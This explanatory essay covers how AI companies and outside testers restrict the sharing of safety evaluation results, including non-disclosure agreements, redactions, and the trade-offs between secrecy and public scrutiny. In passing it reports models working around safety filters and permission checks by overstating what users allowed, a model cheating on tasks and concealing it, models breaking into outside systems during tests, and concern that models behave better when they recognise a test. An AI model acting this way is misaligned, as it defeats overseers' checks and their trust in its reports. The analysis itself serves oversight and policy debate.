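# Confidentiality limits on sharing AI safety test results with employees and the public

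## What do AI companies test for, and who gets to see the results?

AI safety test results are a company's findings about what harm one of its models could do, how the model behaves and how well its safeguards work, along with the methods and records behind those findings. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now also write software and carry out long tasks on their own. The companies that build these models run most of the tests themselves. They also decide who may read the results, within limits that legislators have only recently begun to set.

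### What the tests look for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help to make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that also tests models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the dangers companies most often single out are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

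Some of these tests are question sets that a computer can mark, while others need people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates worked alongside experts in using language models. They had sixteen hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Anthropic wanted to know whether generalists with a model could match specialists in the field, and they very nearly did. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

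Testers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal reveals little about ability. Results from a model without its safeguards are called pre-mitigation results, and results from the same model with them are called post-mitigation results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that a company that publishes only post-mitigation results can make a model look safer than it will be once somebody finds a way around the safeguards.

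Companies also test whether a model deceives its users, ignores instructions or evades supervision when nobody has asked it to do harm. The evidence here consists largely of incidents. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. How reassuring that figure is depends on what the model did in those cases, which a percentage doesn't show.

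Finally, companies test safeguards by attacking them. Staff or hired outsiders try to find a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A successful attack is the most useful result of such a test, and also the one a company has most reason to keep confidential until it has a fix.

### The layers of a result

People speak of "the results" of a test as if they were a single object that a company either publishes or hides. In practice a result has layers, and a company can release one without the next. Take an invented case. A company gives its new model sixty questions, each of which describes a virus culture that has failed in the laboratory and asks what went wrong. Virologists who sat the same test averaged 30 percent. The result then consists of:

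1. The headline conclusion: the model could help someone with basic scientific training towards a weapon, but the safeguards keep the risk low.
2. The scores: 55 percent without safeguards, 4 percent with them, because the safeguarded model refuses most of the questions.
3. The method: which version the team tested, with what tools, how many attempts it allowed, how it marked the answers and how hard it worked to draw out the model's best performance (testers call this elicitation).
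4. The sixty questions and the marking key.
5. The transcripts, meaning everything the model wrote as it worked, often including its intermediate reasoning.

One case suggests that the first two layers are not enough for most purposes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how OpenAI reported a virology test for its model o3. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer from several, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its harder recommended version, which asks for every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

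Conclusions can also rest on scores that the testers only partly trust. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version of the same virology test, where experts averaged 0.221. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where the company considers anything above 0.80 notable. Another test measures whether the model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic warns that the automatic marking for this test may pass designs that would never work and exclude some that might, and it plans to drop the test. Without that warning, readers would not know that the score could be too high or too low.

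### The documents

The main types of document that companies publish about their testing include safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. It usually sets capability thresholds and the protections required once a model reaches them, but it doesn't contain test results. A system card, which some companies call a "model card", comes out with a new model and summarises its tests and safeguards.

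A risk report is a company's written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. It prepares a full version and a redacted version, in which passages are removed or reworded before the report goes to a wider group of readers. Because a risk report covers more than test results, it can reveal problems that test scores would not, such as a filter that performs well under attack but does not run in some conversations. The public learned from the August 2026 report that filters against biological-weapons help had not covered contractors' conversations with the models for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

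### One test and its readers

Suppose the company in the invented case handles its virus-culture test with ordinary care. The testing team holds all five layers. The most detail is lost when the team writes its internal report, before any lawyer or security officer reviews it, because several thousand pages of transcript become a few paragraphs and a chart. The questions stay in a restricted folder because a list of the ways virus cultures fail, with the remedies, is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.

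Other staff may read the internal report or a version of it. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. Even the unredacted report does not include the transcripts.

Under Anthropic's policy, executives and directors routinely receive the full report and the criticisms colleagues made of it, though they could presumably ask for any other layer. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report, then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the board. In the invented company, the directors learn that the model beat the virologists and that one staff member thought the questions were too easy, but they do not see the questions themselves.

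Outside reviewers are organisations independent of an AI company that test its models or check its safety claims, and their access depends on which job they do. Testers run their own questions on the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testers can often only query a model and read its answers, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. Two of them, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers who check a company's safety claims get less access to the model but see more internal documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft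 of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Both kinds of reviewer commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to pass on confidential information.

AI companies share more about their tests with some parts of government than with others. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details with national AI safety institutes, the state bodies that specialise in this work. Legislators have had more difficulty getting information. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company asking for details. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered: which models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, what instructions the models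 had received, and what their reasoning showed. Casar already knew the main finding and was asking for the method, test material and transcripts behind it.

In the invented case, the public gets only a system card with the conclusion, perhaps both scores, and a paragraph on method. The card leaves out the test questions. Reed and colleagues examined three company reports, and none of them included even one sample question from its biology and chemistry tests.

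If the company also publishes a risk report, it will have redacted parts of it. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Much of the intellectual property consists of trade secrets, which the law protects because they are valuable, not generally known and reasonably guarded. The usual example is the details of how a company trains its models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gave narrower grounds for its redactions, which were that the text would have made misuse easier or would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

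When a company redacts part of a report, readers can see that something is missing and ask about it. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, lists one entire appendix only as redacted. Omissions are harder to notice, because a system card that leaves out how many attempts the model had at each question looks complete to a reader who doesn't know to look for that number.

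### Models that stay inside the company

Companies publish a system card when they release a model. METR argued in January 2025 that this timing does not suit AI, because a model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal it from the company's servers, and an employee can misuse it. A model with goals its makers did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere while staff are using it for their daily work. These risks arise during internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. People outside the company may not know that the model exists. METR conceded that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against thieves, and it did not ask companies to announce every ability at once.

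A concrete example of this worry came in August 2026, when Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was using the model heavily for coding, generating data and tasks it carries out on its own, and had no plans to release it. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how far a model could stand in for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for the released Claude Mythos 5, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Model 2 had no system card because it was not launched. The public learned of it because Anthropic's own policy requires risk reports to cover internal models that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Outsiders cannot check that judgement for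 a model that has not been disclosed.

Anthropic also admitted it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. When scores stop being informative, a conclusion rests more on the judgement of staff who have worked with the model, and that judgement is the evidence outside readers are least able to examine.

### From promises to duties

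Disclosure was voluntary at first. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Weeks later, a group of current and former employees of AI companies publicly demanded the right to warn outsiders about risks. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. The early promises left companies a lot of discretion. In October 2024, according to Anthropic's history of its policy (2026), the company promised to release key information about its tests, "not including sensitive details", and Anthropic decided which details were sensitive. Since 2026, companies have also had legal duties. A California statute, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

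Neither the promises nor the statutes settle who needs which parts of a result, or what risks come with sharing them. A legislator may need only the conclusion and a good reason to trust it. A virologist who wants to judge the invented test has to see at least a few of the questions and know how hard the team pushed the model. An employee who suspects that the public version is misleading needs the full version to compare it with. An attacker would learn little from a published score but could use published questions and answers as instructions. Those questions and answers could also end up in the training data of the next model, which would then pass the test from memory.

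## What do confidentiality contracts forbid outside testers to say?

An outside tester who works on a model before its release signs a non-disclosure agreement first and usually sees more of the results than the public ever will. OpenAI published three passages from its testers' agreements in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It describes them as illustrative excerpts from its "agreements", so they may not all come from one contract. Two use the term "Supplier" for the tester. The third uses "Receiving Party" and "Researcher" and grants exceptions that do not appear in the other two, so a tester who signed the "Supplier" wording cannot count on those exceptions.

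### What the clauses cover

In the Supplier wording, confidential information includes whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research while doing the job. It also includes the terms of the agreement, so a tester needs OpenAI's consent even to publish the wording of its own contract. The definition also covers the "Supplier Work Product", which the excerpts don't define but which presumably means the scores, transcripts and reports that the tester produces. OpenAI's testers agree to keep quiet about their own findings as well as what OpenAI tells them, while a simple confidentiality agreement covers only what the other side has told the signer.

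Under the usual exclusions, information is not confidential if it is public through no fault of the tester, if the tester can show that it already had the information, or if the tester received it from a third party that had the right to share it. A tester can therefore keep using test questions it wrote before the work began. The exclusions rarely cover findings, since nobody had them before the test.

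A clause on research publications relaxes some of these limits. The tester may use its work product for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is not commercial, the tester discloses no confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI reviews and approves the text in writing beforehand. Because all three conditions apply, even a paper with no confidential information needs approval.

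The publication clause also covers models that OpenAI has not released. The models, their outputs and any work product from using them are all confidential. The rule applies only if the model is still unreleased when the tester proposes to publish, so a launch can free earlier results from it. But OpenAI applies the rule to individual versions and snapshots (copies of a model saved during development), and testers often work on versions that never reach the public. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave testers early snapshots as well as the candidates for launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies on safety. Testers also work on "helpful-only" versions, which companies do not release because they lack the training to refuse harmful requests. On a literal reading, results from before safeguards were added therefore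 stay confidential if they come from those versions, even after the safeguarded model is released.

The Receiving Party wording is less restrictive. Information stops being confidential two years after it is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A researcher may include results from a generally available version in a noncommercial publication without asking OpenAI, but needs written approval for results from any other version. Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

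### A finding in a version that never comes out

Suppose an outside tester runs the invented virus-culture test for OpenAI in March 2026 on an early snapshot without safeguards. The snapshot scores 55 percent, compared with 30 percent for the virologists. OpenAI then abandons the snapshot and never releases it.

The tester may publish its sixty questions without anyone's consent if it wrote them before the contract. It may also freely publish a general account of how it marks the answers. It needs OpenAI's written permission to publish the score, the transcripts or its own view of what they mean. It probably needs the same permission even to mention that it tested the snapshot, because the snapshot's existence is information about OpenAI's products. The tester can report the finding to OpenAI, which may act on it, publish it, or do neither.

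The two-year limit might let the tester publish in March 2028, but only if it signed the Receiving Party wording. Even then, the two years run from the "disclosure" of the information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has disclosed a score that the tester measured for itself. OpenAI could also argue that the abilities of an unreleased model are a trade secret, and cite the contract as proof that it guarded them. The tester could reply that a dangerous ability in an abandoned snapshot has no commercial value. A court would have to settle the matter, and a small nonprofit may not want to risk a lawsuit.

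The exception for legal duties is narrow. A court order would meet it, and a subpoena probably would. A letter like the one Greg Casar sent to Anthropic does not legally require an answer, so a tester who answered one would be relying on OpenAI's goodwill. The published excerpts contain no exception for warning a government or the public about a danger, although statutes can override a contract, as some do for employees who report risks.

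### A finding that also appears in the public model

Suppose OpenAI releases a later version in June, with safeguards, and the tester runs the sixty questions again from an ordinary account. Under the Receiving Party wording, the tester may publish the new results without approval. OpenAI described its practice the same way in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), saying that testers need approval for results from before release, but not for results from tests they run independently on the public model after release. It gave essentially the same answer a year later.

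The tester will now measure something different, because the public version refuses most of the questions and scores 4 percent. The tester can publish that reassuring score freely but needs permission to publish the earlier, alarming one. It could try to get around the safeguards and measure again, but if it failed, nobody could tell whether the model lacked the ability or the tester lacked the skill. It is also not allowed to reveal that an earlier version had the ability in March, which readers would need to know to judge whether OpenAI had dealt with the problem before launch.

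The Supplier wording also forbids the tester to use confidential information for anything except its work for OpenAI. A tester that repeats a test because it remembers which questions the secret version answered well is arguably using confidential information. OpenAI's survey answers suggest that it would not object, but those answers are not part of the contract.

A tester can avoid these problems by not signing any contract. The page for METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations with "no company involvement", all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR marks every listed evaluation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a partnership. A tester who signs nothing, however, has to wait for the model's release and gets no private information from the developer about how it was made.

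### OpenAI's reasons, and the power to refuse

OpenAI says it reviews what testers publish to protect confidential information and to make sure the facts are right. It also says the agreements are what allow it to share non-public material at all. Testers have received much of this material, including models with fewer safeguards and records of the models' intermediate reasoning. METR accepts much of OpenAI's rationale. It thinks developers benefit from being able to share technical details with outsiders who will not pass them on, and finds it very reasonable that developers check reports for accidental leaks.

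But neither reason seems to require approval of the whole text. A company can protect a training method if it has the power to strike out the passages that describe it, and it can get the facts right by reviewing a draft and sending corrections. With approval power, OpenAI could refuse a publication without pointing to any secret or mistake.

This is the main objection to the arrangement, and METR has put it to its own readers. In its June 2026 report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would look for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone, and METR changed no conclusions because of it. But METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and that the public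 should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. (It is a little odd that communications staff take part in a review for secrets and accuracy, though this may simply be how OpenAI clears everything it puts out.)

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has not used this power to keep bad news out of METR's reports. METR was able to publish that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, and that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. If OpenAI were suppressing findings, it would probably have started with those. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the material that had been removed from the earlier report on GPT-5 consisted of details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of these removals affected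 METR's conclusions or tone.

Still, published reports are weak evidence about whether companies suppress findings. If OpenAI refused to approve a report, the tester could not publish the findings and, because the contract's terms are also confidential, might not be allowed to explain why. A company can also discourage criticism by not inviting the tester back. METR takes no money from AI companies, which removes one form of pressure, but it needs them for access to unreleased models and uses large amounts of free computing credit from them.

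Confidentiality can weaken a report even when the company blocks nothing. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued that OpenAI's models were unlikely to pose certain catastrophic risks over the following six months. The argument relied on an upper limit of 20 hours for the tasks the models would be able to complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. For one of its reasons for thinking the assumptions behind this limit were reasonable, METR says only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about them. METR said it had not verified this information or OpenAI's other assurances. Readers can follow the argument up to that step, but then have to trust both METR and the company that built the model.

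Some agreements omit the approval clause. METR's pilot agreements with four companies in early 2026 gave the companies no right to approve the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but OpenAI still had that right over the GPT-5.6 Sol report a few months later. In between, OpenAI recommended in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that testers' reports describe the tested system, the budget and the methods used to draw out its abilities, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but did not specify who decides whether a concern justifies withholding these details.

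### How METR guards what it is told

A tester has to keep its confidentiality promises in its daily work as well as in its publications. METR wrote in February 2026 that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level at the front of the names of documents and chat channels so that nobody has to remember it. The most restricted level includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR will test it and which company made it.

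At METR, each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both speakers know which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model or read its outputs, and they work on a secret copy of METR's code. New staff practise with mock questioning. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes calendar entries whose titles appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and bets on public prediction markets about matters where staff may have inside knowledge.

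A less obvious mistake is to confirm that METR does *not* have access to something. An employee who answers "no" about four models and declines to answer about a fifth has revealed that METR has access to the fifth. If public information supports the point, staff may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one model scored higher than another in METR's tests. But the policy asks them not to say, except in official communications, that no company has anything close to a given ability. This is probably for the same reason, since if staff regularly gave that reassurance and then stopped, people could infer that a company had come close.

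The rule hampers public debate because some of the people who know most about unreleased models have to discuss AI progress as if they knew only what everyone else knows, and listeners may mistake their silence for a lack of concern. METR probably could not relax the rule and still receive the information.

The precautions protect against attackers as well as careless talk. In August 2026 METR reported two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Another tester, Apollo Research, starts every new project at its strictest level of secrecy and requires staff to justify loosening it, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

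### What other developers and governments have disclosed

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described their terms in general in survey answers, without quoting a contract. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that testers may publish independently after it has reviewed and possibly redacted the text, and that it also writes its own summary of their main findings. Google DeepMind selected only the option that it provides its own summary, and added that it has the final say over what goes into its model cards. Neither company specified in its answers whether the tester's own results count as confidential, or for how long. OpenAI's excerpts are strictest on those points.

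Other developers gave shorter answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI allowed publication after review but did not name its testers, so it is hard to ask them about it. The Chinese company Z.ai claimed the most liberal terms, with no approval needed once the model is released. According to the same comparison, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for outside evaluators to follow strict confidentiality protocols. Developers who sign the code also agree not to store or analyse what testers type into a model without the testers' permission.

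The available evidence about the British government's AI Security Institute is second-hand. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave certain tests by the British institute and its American counterpart as examples. A government may have its own reasons for secrecy, so an unpublished result isn't necessarily a company's decision. The British institute has also summarised an essay in which the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency about methods but for withholding weapons-related data and details of successful jailbreaks.

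The strictest terms may be those for members of the public who look for jailbreaks in return for a reward. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first technique that got GPT-5.5 to answer a set of five forbidden biology questions. Participants had to keep every prompt, answer and finding confidential, although the model was already public. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 in a similar private programme, whose members may disclose that it exists and that they take part. Google lets researchers choose when to publish, but it expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if publication puts users in immediate danger.

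## Which reasons do companies give for withholding results, and how strong is each?

Anthropic sets out its reasons for cutting passages from a risk report in section 3.5 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. It lists four:

1. Legal compliance, which covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
2. Intellectual property, which covers technical details of models and training, trade secrets and "other confidential business information".
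3. Public safety, which covers information that somebody could exploit to cause harm.
4. The personal privacy of individuals.

The list is open-ended, because Anthropic introduces it with the words "include but are not limited to". The company promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason for it, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". Companies also have reasons not on this list. They withhold details of safeguards so that nobody can use them to get around the protections, and test questions so that future models don't learn the answers in training. They also worry that readers will misunderstand a result.

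The strength of a reason depends largely on which part of the result a company wants to withhold. For example, the danger of publishing a list of questions about culturing viruses doesn't justify withholding the number of questions.

### Legal duties and privacy

A company has little choice when the state forbids publication. Anthropic tests what its models know about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the country's warheads, and said in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) that it does not publish the results. This secrecy plausibly has to cover everything more detailed than the overall conclusion, because even a list of the questions the model answered correctly would reveal which claims about weapons are true. Anthropic still disclosed that the tests took place and who ran them with it.

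Contracts with third parties are a weaker legal reason, because a company chooses what to sign. Suppose a company buys its sixty virus-culture questions from a supplier, and both agree to keep the scores confidential. The company now has a legal duty not to publish them, but it helped set the terms. The supplier may have had a good reason to ask for the clause, such as protecting questions that it sells to other developers, and readers could judge that reason if they knew about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades thirteen companies on what they disclose, and it has a sensible rule that a company withholding something because of a contract generally still gets the point if it is clear about the contract.

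Privacy is a reason to withhold a small part of the lower layers, namely the names of staff and test participants, and conversations with real users. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do on its own was a small survey of employees. Publishing the answers with names could embarrass people who had told their employer something unwelcome, and they might be less frank next time. In a small group, even job titles could identify them. But METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. Anthropic could help readers judge this without naming anyone, by publishing how many people answered, what it asked them and how far they disagreed.

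### Trade secrets and raw reasoning

Intellectual property is mostly a reason to withhold test methods, because it is hard to explain how a team tested a model without revealing something about how the company built it. The best argument for secrecy here is that publication is irreversible. A trade secret permanently loses its legal protection once its owner publishes it, and rivals keep what they learn from it. Anthropic even reserves the right to withhold a passage from outside reviewers if showing it to them would endanger its legal right to keep the passage confidential. It expects to do this rarely, and it rules out withholding a passage merely because it is sensitive.

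The redactions in Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report covered how the company filters its training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations and how far its internal research had progressed. METR read the redacted passages and agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that publishing them would plausibly help competitors.

One could object that competitors should benefit from some of this information. If a company finds a good way to filter dangerous biology out of its training data, the public is safer when rivals copy it. The company has not made public whether the redacted details were of that kind. Competition also does not force every company into secrecy. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, and how that sum was divided between data, experiments and training. But IBM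 is not competing to build the most capable model, so it probably had less to lose from disclosure than Anthropic would.

Confidentiality is difficult to judge when the withheld information is itself evidence for a safety claim. In the pilot report, Anthropic needed to show that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of its evidence was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation behind a model adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A rival could use that number to work out how fast Anthropic was advancing. METR thought Anthropic was right to redact it, but considered it important to its own assessment and recommended that the public version summarise what was missing. Anthropic then added that it had given METR such an estimate. Readers still can't check the number, but they know what kind of evidence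 it is and that METR has seen an estimate of this kind.

In 2025 Anthropic weighed commercial sensitivity against public benefit, but section 3.5 does not require this for intellectual property. Anthropic now says it aims to minimise redactions and, when it has outside reviewers, asks them whether the balance is reasonable.

Transcripts raise a separate problem because they often contain the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. When OpenAI decided in September 2024 to hide the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from users, it named competitive advantage among its reasons. Rivals can train their own models to imitate such text and may not need much of it. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing open model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models, and it beat an early version of o1 at competition mathematics.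 A safety test can easily produce that many transcripts, since sixty questions with twenty attempts each make 1,200.

The comparison overstates the danger somewhat. Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, while transcripts from a virus-culture test would all concern virus cultures. The risk is still a good reason to withhold the full set, but a much weaker reason to withhold a handful of short extracts, which nobody could train a model on. OpenAI seems to accept this distinction, since it had METR remove some of the longer extracts of the model's reasoning from the GPT-5 report.

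Short extracts of a model's reasoning can also be unusually informative. METR disagreed with Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6 mainly because it thought the model might recognise a test and behave better during it. A model's reasoning is one of the few places where a reader might see that the model has noticed it is being tested.

### Biology and cyberattacks

Public safety is the strongest reason for withholding the questions, marking key and transcripts of a biology test. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons, and a good test puts that expertise in writing. A transcript of a correct answer is nearly as useful to an attacker as the marking key. Nobody could withdraw the information once it was released, and it would stay dangerous for as long as the biology stayed the same.

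Cyberattack tests are different because their most dangerous details usually become less dangerous with time. A transcript may record a working attack on a flaw that nobody has fixed, and publishing it then would be reckless. It is much less dangerous after the software's maintainers release a fix and most users install it. Security researchers who find a flaw therefore commonly give the maintainers a set period, often ninety days, before publishing. AI companies could do the same with many cyber results. They would have more reason to withhold a general technique for finding flaws, because attackers could still use it after any particular flaw was fixed.

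The argument that disclosure is dangerous gets weaker in the higher layers. An attacker might use published scores to choose between chatbots, but could also learn a good deal by trying them. A company that announces stricter safeguards because its model has become dangerous has already disclosed the main finding.

A company also decides for itself what counts as dangerous, and Anthropic's wording has become broader. In 2025 it redacted text that it expected to "directly increase" the risk of misuse. The 2026 policy covers any information that "could be exploited to cause harm". A security officer who read that phrase broadly could apply it to almost anything, including the fact that a safeguard has a weakness.

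### Does openness weaken safeguards?

Companies cite security to protect two different things, the model itself, which they want to keep thieves from copying, and the filters and monitors that stop users from getting dangerous help. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester with access to the filters can learn their weaknesses and how to bypass them, which would help an attacker if it leaked. They also mention that testers can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, so data that looks harmless may reveal how the model is built.

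Wan and colleagues respond to the common claim that openness about security undermines it. One of their hundred criteria is whether a company discloses how it prevents theft or unauthorised release of its model. They accept that the trade-offs are complex, but think a company can meet this criterion with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google both disclose enough to meet it, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

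In October 2024 Anthropic published a long list of its planned security controls, described in general terms that it said would not compromise its defences. The list includes requiring more than one person to authorise access to the model, sweeping the offices for listening devices, and planting fake copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to catch intruders. Disclosing the fake copies probably makes theft harder, because a thief learns that some of the files are bait but Anthropic did not publish which ones.

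This refutes the claim that any openness about security weakens it, but it doesn't show that companies could safely publish everything they now withhold. Anthropic and Google chose which measures to describe, and presumably chose those that were least harmful to reveal. METR, which wants companies to disclose more, conceded in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that transparency sometimes trades off against security.

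The reply is also weaker for filters than for locks. Cryptographers have long held that a good system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A filter against biological-weapons questions is a model that has learned to recognise dangerous text, and it has no key. An attacker with a copy of it, or a detailed enough description, could search privately for phrasings it misses.

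A company has much less reason to conceal a weakness once it has fixed it. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the gap in its contractor filters after the gap had ended, as The Next Web reported.

### Leaked questions and misread scores

Companies have reason to withhold even harmless test questions, because the next model could learn the answers in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI built a troubleshooting test from laboratory procedures that it said were not available online, partly so that the model could not have seen them before. If OpenAI published the whole test, it would have to write another, and good biology questions take experts a long time to write.

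Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from pointing out bad ones. A company could publish a few questions and stop using them without compromising the rest of the test. It could also search its training data for the test questions and report how many it found. Wan and colleagues found that no company in their index adequately disclosed this overlap, so readers have to trust that keeping the questions secret has worked.

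The risk that readers will misunderstand results is harder to find as a formal reason for redaction. OpenAI comes closest in saying it reviews testers' reports partly to check the facts. The worry is reasonable. If a company announced that its model beat virologists at rescuing failed virus cultures, many people would assume that anyone could get this help from the public version, even though it refuses most of the questions. Numbers can also be wrong in ways only the testers know about.

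This happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The original score misled readers because they had too little information, and telling them about the flaw was the remedy. But a company might hesitate to do that because admitting one mistake makes readers suspect others, as METR did.

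### Splitting one evaluation

Suppose the invented company must now decide what to publish about its virus-culture test. Besides running the sixty questions, its staff made 2,000 jailbreak attempts, six of which got past the safeguards. The "expert protocol" covers how many virologists took the test, what they specialised in, how long they had and what they could look up.

| Part | Use to an attacker | Use to a rival | What a reader could check |
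|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion: the model could help, but safeguards keep the risk low | Very little | Very little | Nothing by itself |
| Pass rate: 55 percent without safeguards, 4 percent with them, 30 percent for virologists | Very little | Little, if the model is public | Whether the model beat the experts |
| Sample size: sixty questions | None | None | Whether the gap could be luck |
| Task list, with the marking key | A great deal | Some | Whether the questions have much to do with weapons |
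| Expert protocol | Very little | Very little | Whether the comparison with virologists is fair |
| Transcripts | A great deal | A great deal | Whether the model reasoned, guessed or recognised the test |
| Safeguard failure rate: six in 2,000 | Some | Little | Whether the safeguards do keep the risk low |

The pass rate, sample size and expert protocol don't help an attacker or a rival very much, and together they let a reader check the first half of the conclusion. No attacker could use the number of questions, for example, but a reader needs it to judge how precise the 55 percent score is. With sixty questions, 55 percent means 33 correct answers, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 13 points either way. The model's true rate is therefore probably between 42 and 68 percent, well above the virologists' 30. With only twenty questions, the range would be about 33 to 77 percent,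 and its lower end is close to the virologists' average, which is itself uncertain.

The protocol for testing the experts is just as important. If the virologists had two minutes per question and no internet access, their 30 percent score may reflect the time limit more than their knowledge of virology. The company would have to leave out the participants' names, and perhaps their employers, but nothing else in the protocol seems sensitive.

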